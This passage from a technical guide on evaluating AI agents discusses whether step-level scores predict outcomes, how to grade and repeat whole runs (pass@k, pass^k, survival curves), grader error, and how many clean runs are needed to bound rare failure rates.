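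The early signal was better in programming tasks, where actions leave lasting changes. GLM-4.7's confidence during the run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 on command-line tasks and 0.56 to 0.62 on the research questions. The refund agent is more like the programming case because its payments are also lasting changes. In the research tasks, restarting the run when the final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it, but restarting after a wrong payment would not recover the money, so the company can do less with a signal that arrives at the end.

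#### Where a run is lost

A different way to find the important steps is to restart the agent from points within a failed run and see how often it still succeeds. Shen and colleagues define the *prefix value* of a run after step $t$ as

$$V(h_t)=P(\text{success}\mid h_t,\ B-t\ \text{steps left}),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far and $B$ is the maximum number of steps, here 100. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted the successes. In one failed run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 but in none of 32 from step 6. At step 6, it had run an ordinary file search that led it to the wrong part of the program.

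They did this for 47 failed runs of their main agent, using about 331 continuations per run. The largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. In about 81% of these decisive steps, the agent only read something. A grader would probably mark most of them as fine, so an average over steps would hardly change at the point where the chance of success fell most.

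However, the location of a single decisive step is uncertain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the exact step in only 28% of repetitions. The point after which the agent had almost no chance of success left was easier to establish and came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

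A second, weaker agent had a similar median of 27%, and 9 of its 60 failed runs were lost only at the last step. These figures are harder to interpret because 58% of that agent's continuations ran out of steps, more than the study's checks allowed. Runs counted as lost often had too few steps left.

The same data can be used to test step labels. Four language models read each transcript and marked the first mistake, following the rubric that Rahman and colleagues used to label agent failures. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step, and the two newest models marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. So such a grader may give a low score to a step that did not lower the chance of success and a high score to one that did.

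Restarting failing runs at a point chosen from the measured chances of success would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to an estimated 57%. Restarting wherever a language model flagged a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The 57% estimate assumes that the evaluator never restarts a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, less than the predicted 45% but more than the estimated 26% if the runs had continued without a restart.

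#### Average progress curves

Evaluators sometimes plot average progress against time to see where agents struggle. Suppose ten runs each solve the task in a single move, one at step 10, one at step 20 and so on up to step 100. The average distance from the solution falls by a tenth of its starting value every ten steps. At step 50 it is half its starting value, although no run is ever halfway.

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in real runs. It measures how much of a known correct fix is still missing from the code at each point. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same success rate, and both usually wrote the fix in a single edit (in 70% and 77% of runs, respectively). Gemini's average curve was nonetheless smooth and nearly straight, mainly because the timing of its edits varied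 more.

Gemini's runs also lost more of their earlier progress. At its peak, the average loss was about three times as large as for Opus. A company that treated this backtracking as a sign of poor work would rank Gemini lower, although the two models solved the same number of bugs. How an agent works can affect cost, but the evaluator has to check that a measure of it predicts the outcome before substituting it for the outcome.

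### Intermediate goals and warning signs

An evaluator can apply the same test to any partial measure. When the measure is a yes-or-no sign of good work, the AUROC simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12(1+a-b),$$

where $a$ is the share of successful runs with the sign and $b$ is the share of failed runs with it.

Coding benchmarks often give partial credit for finding the right file. Majgaonkar and colleagues checked whether each agent had changed all the files that the official fix changes. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs, SWE-agent changed all of them in 95.9% of successful runs and 81.4% of failed ones, so predicting success from this check gives an AUROC of only 0.57. Across the study's three agents and two sets of bugs, the AUROC ranges from 0.57 to 0.66.

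A stricter measure does not necessarily predict the outcome better. On the same 300 bugs, OpenHands changed the same functions as the official fix in 26.6% of its successful runs and 27.2% of its failed ones, so this measure predicted success no better than chance. Many correct fixes change different code from the official one, so measuring closeness to the official fix penalises them too.

*Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) tested a warning sign that can be seen only by reading the whole run. The sign is that the agent states a conflict in its reasoning and then goes ahead without resolving it. For example, an agent had to recover a network in which no arrow could point to node U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing to U, and the agent remarked on the contradiction. It then reversed the arrows without asking why they were there, and the run failed.

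Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 runs of a Qwen model on command-line tasks and flagged 16 of them. Of the flagged runs, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). The AUROC was 0.74. Three examples in the judge's instructions came from the same 44 runs, but leaving those out hardly changed the result.

Pandya and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, counting words such as "however", "but" and "wait" in the agent's reasoning. Of the 21 runs with the most such words, 90% failed, compared with 39% of the rest. The method's AUROC was 0.78. When they selected the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed, one fewer than in the judge's selection. The judge therefore costs more to run but has no clear advantage as a predictor. It does identify a specific step for a person to check, though nobody compared its flags with human judgements.

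A check on one system may not carry over to another. On 43 runs of a Gemma model, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, for an AUROC of 0.58. Thirteen of the 43 runs contained no written reasoning, so the judge had nothing to read. Longer runs of the Qwen model failed more often than shorter ones, by 24 percentage points, while longer runs of the Gemma model failed slightly less often. The sign also came late, at a median of 83% to 84% of the way through the failed runs in which it appeared.

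### Open-loop scores and driving

Research on self-driving cars has the longest record of checking per-step averages against outcomes. The open-loop test replays a human's drive and measures how far the system's steering or planned path differs from the human's. In the closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated car.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained many driving models and measured both their prediction error and how well they drove in a simulator. Average prediction error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. A small error on every frame may only make the car wobble, while one large error at a junction can cause a crash.

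Choosing better validation data and error measures improved the relationship considerably. The default average was therefore a poor choice, but recorded data can still be useful.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a sharper conflict on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real journeys. Its open-loop score compares a planned path with the human driver's over several seconds. Its closed-loop scores measure things such as progress, comfort and collisions in simulation. All the scores are out of 100.

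| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop scores |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner that sees only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 and 54 |
| Rule-based planner | 42 | 93 and 92 |

The two closed-loop scores come from simulations in which the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. The learned planner copies the human path best while ignoring all other traffic. The rule-based planner drives much better but often takes a different path or speed from the human. Dauner and colleagues concluded that copying the human path and driving are misaligned tasks that developers should treat separately. Adding more recorded journeys would not fix the ranking, because the open-loop score here differs systematically from driving quality, not just through noise.

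Later work has tried to improve open-loop tests. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generated artificial camera views from positions the car might drift to, and gave more weight to those closest to where the system was likely to go. Without running a full simulation, this tests whether the system can recover from an error. Across planners, the scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results ($R^2=0.8$), compared with 70% for the best existing open-loop method.

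Both figures are much better than the older results suggest. But an $R^2$ of 0.8 still leaves a typical prediction error of about 45% ($\sqrt{0.2}$) of the standard deviation of closed-loop scores. An evaluator could use such a test to discard clearly bad planners without running closed-loop tests, but would need them to choose between two good ones.

### Legal next moves and forced detours

A model can also score almost perfectly on a step test because the recorded situations never require the ability the evaluator cares about. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. When given the start of a route, the models almost always proposed a legal next turn, so by that test they appeared to have learned the street map.

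The next test was whether the models' predictions were consistent with any map. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same next turns, but the models often treated them differently. Maps reconstructed from the models' output contained streets that don't exist.

The weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones. The share of trips that reached their destination by a valid route fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A human driver with a correct map would have found another way. The next-turn score hadn't changed, because it was measured on routes without detours. As with the synthetic optimiser described earlier, accuracy on recorded steps didn't show what would happen once the run left the recorded path.

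A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model adapts to new tasks as though it had learned the rules behind its training data. Models trained on planetary orbits predicted orbits well but did not apply Newton's laws when adapted to related physics problems. The models seemed to have learned shortcuts specific to each task.

These models were much smaller and more specialised than commercial agents, so their failure rates don't transfer, but the test design does. An evaluator of the refund agent could change something in the middle of a run, such as closing a customer's account just before the payment, and compare the success rate with that of undisturbed runs. If the two groups have similar step averages but very different success rates, the average does not cover the situations that matter.

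### When a weak relationship shows little

A low AUROC or correlation doesn't prove that an average is useless, because several common flaws in the check can hide a real relationship.

**Too few failures.** The precision of an AUROC depends on the number of runs in the smaller group. If a measure has no predictive value and the runs are independent, the standard error of its AUROC is approximately

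$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

for $m$ successes and $n$ failures. With ten of each, this is 0.13, so chance alone would produce values from about 0.24 to 0.76. With 100 of each, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58. A test with 1,000 runs and only five failures is still a small test for this purpose.

*Strained Coherence* reports a 20-point gap with Gemma that was not statistically significant ($p=0.31$). But a rough 95% interval runs from −10 to +50 points, which includes both no effect and the 47-point gap found with Qwen.

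Thousands of runs from five systems are not enough to check how well an average ranks systems, because each system contributes only one data point to the ranking. With five systems, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.96, assuming roughly normal data. Adding different models helps more than adding versions of the same model, because the versions tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

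**Narrow range.** If the systems being compared are all about equally good, noise will dominate any relationship between the average and the outcome. Suppose the correlation between mean step score and run success is 0.8 across a wide range of agents. If the evaluator keeps only agents whose step scores spread a quarter as widely, the correlation falls to about 0.32, assuming a linear relationship with constant scatter. The average can still be good enough to discard weak agents, but the lower correlation is the relevant one for choosing among the finalists.

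**Noisy outcome labels.** Suppose half the runs succeed, and a grader gets the outcome wrong at random in a share $e$ of runs. An AUROC of $A$ then appears as

$$\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

A measure with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to have 0.75 when 15% of the outcomes are mislabeled at random. Real graders don't err at random, and if they tend to accept failed runs that look polished, their errors can make a step average look more predictive than it is, because polished runs have high step scores.

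An evaluator with only five failed runs, or only one system to test, can't establish that the average predicts the outcome. An inconclusive result doesn't support relying on the average, so it is safer to grade whole runs directly.

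## Scoring whole runs and repeating them

An evaluator who grades whole runs has to decide what to record about each run, how to combine repeated runs of the same task, and how much to trust the grades.

### What to record about each run

Suppose the refund agent works through three queues of twenty requests.

- In run A, it pays every refund correctly but skips the identity check on request 7.
- In run B, it settles fifteen requests correctly and hands the other five to staff.
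- In run C, it pays the refund for request 7 to a stranger and settles the other nineteen correctly.

| Label | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success: the payment table is right | yes | no | no |
| Any violation | yes | no | yes |
| First violation | request 7 | none | request 7 |
| Partial credit: share of requests settled correctly | 100% | 75% | 95% |

Final success doesn't record the skipped identity check in run A. The violation label doesn't record whether the agent did the work, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on it. The time of the first violation doesn't distinguish a skipped check from a lost payment, and it leaves out everything that happens afterwards, including repairs.

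Partial credit ranks run C above run B, although B did no harm and C lost a customer's money. It also rewards unfinished work, which may be useless to the user. It still helps compare agents that never finish, such as models that get part of the way through AISI's simulated attack.

Wang and colleagues define three kinds of ending. In a *task completion*, the required result holds at the end. In a *policy-compliant completion*, the agent also took only authorised actions and broke no rule. In a *safe termination*, the agent stopped or handed over in a way the task allows. Run A is a completion that breaks policy, B is a safe termination if the company permits handovers, and C is neither. An evaluator can report the shares of runs that end in compliant completions, completions with a violation, safe terminations and other failures. These four shares add up to 100%, and a good result can't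 offset a bad one.

*Thinkingbox*, the set of business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, grades whole runs automatically. A program compares the final database with the required state and checks for extra changes, such as an update to the wrong customer's record. A run passes only if it meets every condition. Many failed runs took valid actions and ended normally, so a normal closing message was a poor sign of success.

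The designers also removed tasks whose checks depended on the agent's sequence of tool calls, because such checks can penalise a run for reaching the correct result by a different route. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, tested eleven models on operating phone apps and found that 51.24% of successful runs contained a detour or a loop. Opening the wrong screen and going back usually only takes extra time, so this figure doesn't mean that half the successes were bad. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate and the lowest score for recovering from detours, and poor recovery would matter if a wrong turn could change something permanently.

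#### Time to the first failure

The time of the first failure is most useful when the evaluator combines it over many runs in a *survival curve*, which shows the share of runs that have not yet failed at each point. The table uses invented results from 100 runs of the refund agent, 13 of which stopped early because the test server crashed.

| Requests | Clean runs at the start | First violations | Clean runs that crashed at the end of the block | Chance of a first violation | Share still clean |
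|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 4 | 6 | 4% | 96% |
| 6–10 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 86% |
| 11–15 | 80 | 4 | 6 | 5% | 82% |
| 16–20 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 20% | 66% |

The fifth column is the hazard introduced earlier, and the last column is the running product of the chances of staying clean in each block. This is a simple form of the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which uses each run for as long as the evaluator could observe it. Counting the crashed runs as clean would give 69%, which is too high because some of them would have failed later. Leaving them out would give 64%, which is too low because it ignores the requests they handled without a violation.

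The method assumes that crashes are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If the agent overloads the server when it gets confused, the crashed runs were probably heading for a violation. Gupta and colleagues avoid having to judge whether crashes are related to behaviour by counting every failure against the agent, including failures of the test equipment, because removing runs can inflate the score. Their rule suits a success rate, but a survival curve for violations should treat a crash as a missing observation, and the evaluator should report the number of crashes beside the curve.

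In the table, the risk is highest in the last five requests. If long sessions cause this, the company could split each queue into two sessions of ten requests, and about 75% of queues would stay clean ($0.864^2$). Splitting wouldn't help if the last requests are harder, so the test should put requests in random order.

### Repeating a task

A survival curve combines runs of many tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent handles the same task reliably. To measure that, the evaluator has to repeat each task and then summarise the repeats with pass@k, introduced earlier for dangerous capabilities, or *pass^k*, the chance that all k runs succeed.

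Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an airline's or shop's agent for something, such as an earlier flight. The agent must follow the company's rules while talking to the customer and changing the database. A run passes if a program finds that the final database matches the expected one.

Current agents do much worse on pass^k than on a single attempt. On Thinkingbox, which extends the same idea to more kinds of business, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts, but its pass^20 was 47.53%. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts and its pass@20 was 89.35%, but its pass^20 was only 10.93%. Retrying would help Qwen only if someone could recognise a successful attempt and undo the others.

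#### Estimating the two measures

Suppose the evaluator runs a task $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard estimators,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and average each over the tasks. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. The second formula is therefore the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. It can't estimate pass^k for a $k$ larger than $n$.

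Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, and the company wants to estimate pass^8. Of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, nine leave out the failed run, so the estimate is $9/45=0.20$. Putting the measured success rate into the formula for independent runs is simpler and gives $0.9^8=0.43$. The two estimates differ because the simpler method treats 0.9 as the true success rate, but an agent with a higher or lower rate could also succeed in 9 of 10 runs. The simpler method overstates pass^8 on average, because overestimates of the rate raise the result more than underestimates lower it.

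The table shows this for an agent whose true success rate is 0.9, so that its true pass^8 is 0.43.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Estimate from counting groups | Estimate from the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 39% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 0 | 0.06 or less |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Counting groups gives the right answer on average, but it is unreliable for a single task because one failure lowers the estimate from 1.00 to 0.20. Averaging over hundreds of tasks smooths out these jumps but doesn't remove the excess in the last column, which affects every task with an uncertain outcome. For pass@k, the simpler method instead gives results that are too low.

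The difference matters most when $k$ is close to $n$. With 20 runs and $k=20$, a task with 19 successes gets 0 from the first method and $0.95^{20}=0.36$ from the second. Published pass^k figures are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same method and $n$.

#### What counts as a repeat

Both estimators treat every group of $k$ runs as equally informative. This requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information about which ones succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* makes a slightly stronger assumption, that the agent and its environment stay fixed and the runs of a task are independent of one another. Different tasks don't have to be independent. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) proves this for a related measure, in which each of the $k$ attempts comes from a different agent.

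Several common practices break this condition. If refunds from the first run are still in the database during the second, the agent faces a different task, which is why Thinkingbox resets the database before each attempt. If the developer updates the model mid-test, the early and late runs come from different agents. Stopping at the first success also biases the count, because the result then determines the number of runs.

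Runs can also be exchangeable with one another and still differ from the runs in future use. If the evaluator does all ten runs on an afternoon when the order database is slow, the result measures performance under those conditions. Spreading the runs over several days gives a better forecast for a year of work.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the cruder mistake of applying the estimator to the unit tests within one run. In an invented example, one agent passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Neither has produced a working program, but the estimator gives them pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.00, respectively. The second agent scores higher only because its task has fewer tests.

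Repeated runs are still necessary when a model's deliberate randomness is turned off. Bjarnason and colleagues also ran their coding agents with the temperature, which controls this randomness, set to zero. The results still varied between runs, and one agent using DeepSWE-preview solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of bugs. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded. Temperature can also change how well an agent performs. The DeepSWE agent solved 20.4% of bugs at zero and 31.4% at its recommended temperature, so an evaluator should use the settings that the company will use.

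#### Whether repeats are worth the cost

An average can stay stable across repeated runs while the results of individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeats of a coding evaluation with the model GLM-5.1. The overall quality index barely moved, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 sometimes passed and sometimes failed. One run could be enough for someone who needs only the index, but anyone who will rely on the agent for a particular job needs repeated runs, even though running every task ten times costs ten times as much as running it once.

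Repeating only the cases that vary saves money but can miss unstable ones. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 passes five times out of five 59% of the time, so some of the 15 cases that looked stable may not be. *Hierarchical* also notes that more repeats can't correct a set of tasks that differs from the company's own work. If the evaluator can do only a few runs in total, testing more kinds of request is often more useful than repeating the same ones.

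Repeated runs also help compare versions of an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then compares two versions by the tasks whose status changed. Suppose a new version gains 30 such tasks out of 500 and loses 20. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time, so the net gain of ten is weak evidence of improvement. Both versions need the same number of runs, because a task with a success rate of 0.9 has a 59% chance of counting as consistently solved after five runs but only a 12% chance after twenty.

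### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k covers only whether runs succeed. In a February 2026 study, Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve measures in four groups, borrowing the groups from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They used the measures on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files.

| Group | What they measured | What they found |
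|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kind and order of actions, and in cost | Outcomes often differed. Agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders. |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions, as a share of normal success | Most models coped with tool failures and new formats. Rewording hurt some models much more than others. |
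| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for runs that succeed | The match improved in recent models. The second property improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Recent models broke rules less often, and severe violations were rare. |

Their overall score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

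Their measure of outcome consistency, $(2p-1)^2$, needs to be read beside the success rate $p$. The table compares it with pass^5.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A task that the agent never solves scores 1, and one that it solves 90% of the time scores only 0.64, so an agent can raise its average by failing a task every time. The gap between pass@k and pass^k has the same weakness. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on one group of 48 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks, the gap was zero because the agent never succeeded.

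The measure also depends on the number of runs. An agent that has a 50% chance of succeeding on each run has a true score of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.20 on average, because chance produces uneven splits such as three successes and two failures. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable.

These scores are also averages over tasks, so they can hide changes on individual tasks. For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate with reworded instructions by the normal success rate. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording. With new wording, it fails 15 of those and solves 15 others. The ratio is 1, as it would be if wording had no effect, but the outcome changed on 30 tasks. An evaluator should count the tasks that changed as well as compare the totals.

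Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from capability. The first is that a capable enough model would also be reliable. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be, but current models are far from that. The second is that variation can be good, for example in a tool for generating ideas. They reply that users can leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. In their default score, however, an agent loses points for reaching correct results by different routes, so a company that doesn't need to audit the route should leave that part out.

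### How far to trust the grades

All of these measures depend on correct grades. A program that grades runs by checking a database can make the same mistake every time. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and accuracy was higher across the board. Their measures of predictability also improved, because an agent looks overconfident when a faulty answer key marks its correct answers wrong.

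Some violations don't show up in a database, so they have to be found by reading the transcript. Rabanser and colleagues gave GPT-4o each transcript with a list of rules and told it to quote the evidence for any violation. They included exceptions, such as not penalising an agent for refusing a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. They list the reliability of this judge as a limitation of their study.

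Reading runs can also correct the explanation for a failure. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and identify where each one first went wrong. In 37 of 88 runs that people had already labelled, Claude chose an earlier step than they did. The choices can differ without either being wrong, because the people had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest error that led to it.

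A text search also showed that 26 of 58 runs of one system had ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. These runs were failures, so the pass rate was correct, but most of the existing labels named an agent other than the coordinator as the cause.

#### Measuring agreement

An evaluator can check a model judge by having people grade a sample of the same runs without seeing its verdicts. Overall agreement is misleading when violations are rare. If 5% of runs contain a violation, a judge that never reports one agrees with people on 95% of them. The evaluator should calculate agreement separately for the runs the judge passed and the runs it flagged.

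The Thinkingbox researchers ran this kind of check on their simulated customers, who sometimes invent facts and can spoil a run through no fault of the agent. Two models judged whether 19,390 customer messages had a basis in the task, and two people reviewed 120 of them. The people usually agreed when the models judged that a message had a basis, but agreed much less often when the models flagged a message as having none. Discarding every run with a flagged message would therefore throw out many valid runs.

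Agreement also depends on how much detail the label requires. In ATBench, reviewers rarely changed a safe-or-unsafe verdict, but annotators' labels for how a run had failed often differed from the final label. Scores should use the simple verdict, and the detailed labels are better for deciding what to fix.

#### What wrong grades do to pass^k

Suppose a grader wrongly fails a share $a$ of successful runs and wrongly passes a share $b$ of failed ones. An agent with a true success rate of $p$ then appears to have

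$$p'=p(1-a)+(1-p)b.$$

If the errors are independent between runs, pass^k becomes $p'^k$, so even a small error has a large effect when $k$ is large. The table shows a perfect agent on 100 tasks.

| Grading error | Success per attempt | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The grader wrongly fails 2% of runs at random | 98% | 67% |
| The answer key is wrong for 2 of the 100 tasks | 98% | 98% |

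The success rate is the same in the last two rows, but random grading errors make a perfect agent look unreliable. Errors can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the true success rate is 90% and the grader passes a quarter of failed runs, the measured pass^8 is 0.54, but the true value is 0.43.

For this reason, a person should check any failure on a task that the agent otherwise always solves. In the example with nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 would rise from 0.20 to 1.00 if the one failure were a grading error. But checking failures alone can only raise the score. Automatic graders also accept some failed runs, as those for web agents did, so the person should also read a random sample of the runs that passed.

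## Rare failures, the number of runs and the pass rule

Even if the refund agent makes no unauthorised payment in its test runs and every run is graded correctly, the company still needs to know how high the true rate of such payments could be and what rate it can accept.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If runs fail independently with probability $p$, the probability that none of $n$ runs fails is $(1-p)^n$. So 82% of the time, a test of 200 runs will miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

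After a clean test, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model has no failures in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs. A clean result on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, lowers the limit only to 0.57%. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would get a clean result 59% of the time.

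A test can also allow some failures if it has more runs. The table gives the number of runs at which the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit falls below 1% or 0.1%. The last column shows how often an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass the test for 1%.

| Failures allowed | Runs to rule out 1% | Runs to rule out 0.1% | Chance that the 0.1% agent passes the test for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
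| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 99% |

The smallest test rejects a good agent about a quarter of the time, even though the agent is ten times better than the limit.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained control policies, uses the same calculation with a looser standard. It needs about 45 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 5% with 90% confidence. To save money, it suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. An evaluator who does this has to account for the added runs when setting the pass rule. Suppose the company passes an agent after 299 clean runs, but extends the test to 473 runs if one fails and passes the agent if there are no more failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% now passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. Requiring 368 clean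 runs, or at most one failure in 555 if the test is extended, keeps its overall chance of passing below 5%.

Comparing the failure rates of two agents takes more runs than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. According to Kaur, detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with the usual 80% probability requires about 3,679 prompts for each system.

A test with no failures is also weak evidence of safety if a bad agent would have passed it. If none of the simulated customers claims someone else's refund, every agent will look safe. Kaur recommends running the test on a positive control, which is a system known to have the problem, and measuring how often the test exposes it. The company could remove the identity check from a copy of its agent and count how many test runs end in a wrong payment.

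### Repeats of the same few tasks

All these figures depend on the runs being independent. Suppose the company's 300 runs are ten repeats of each of 30 queues. If only some queues contain a trap, running a harmless queue ten times gives little more information than running it once.

The *intra-cluster correlation* $\rho$ measures how alike the repeats are. It is 0 if repeats of a task are as different as runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. A standard correction divides the number of runs by the *design effect*,

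$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of repeats per task. With ten repeats and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 runs count as about 158. Kaur warns that this is only a rough correction for rare failures and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own failure rate. The table applies that model to 300 clean runs on 30 queues.

| Correlation between repeats | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
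|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% |

In the last row, the test provides only as much information as 30 independent runs. The evaluator can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because every repeat ended the same way, so they have to assume a value or avoid the problem by using 300 different queues.

The evaluator also has to count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of affected prompts, about 1.2%, but not the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users. Similarly, a tester who sends an agent 100 probes, each based on the last reply, has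 run one trial, because the probes depend on each other.

#### Variation between rounds

Bjarnason and colleagues also treated their ten attempts at each bug as ten rounds of the whole benchmark, to measure how much an unchanged agent's score varies. Across twelve set-ups and 60,000 runs, the best and worst rounds of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Developers often claim improvements of two or three points from a single round, but improvements that small could be due to chance.

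The number of rounds needed for each agent follows from the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the difference $\delta$ to be detected:

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The factor 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point difference takes nine rounds, or 4,500 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36 rounds.

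These rounds show which agent is better on these 500 bugs. A company with other bugs needs to know what NIST calls generalized accuracy. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov explains this as performance on a broader population of similar questions, whereas benchmark accuracy covers only a fixed set.

The score of the DeepSWE agent that succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. If the 500 bugs were a random sample, a single round of one run per bug would estimate the success rate on all similar bugs with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Ten rounds on the same bugs would reduce this only to about 1.6, because repeating them doesn't reduce the error from which bugs were sampled. The same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different bugs would reduce it to about 0.7.

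*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) found a similar need for large samples when comparing the actions an agent could take after a failure. When the best action's success rate was 40 points above the next best, 128 runs per action were enough to establish the best one in 97.9% of trials. When the gap was six points, even 512 runs per action were almost never enough. The study used a cautious test. A standard test would need fewer runs, but still about 1,600 per action to detect a five-point gap around a 50% success rate.

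### Many attempts after a clean test

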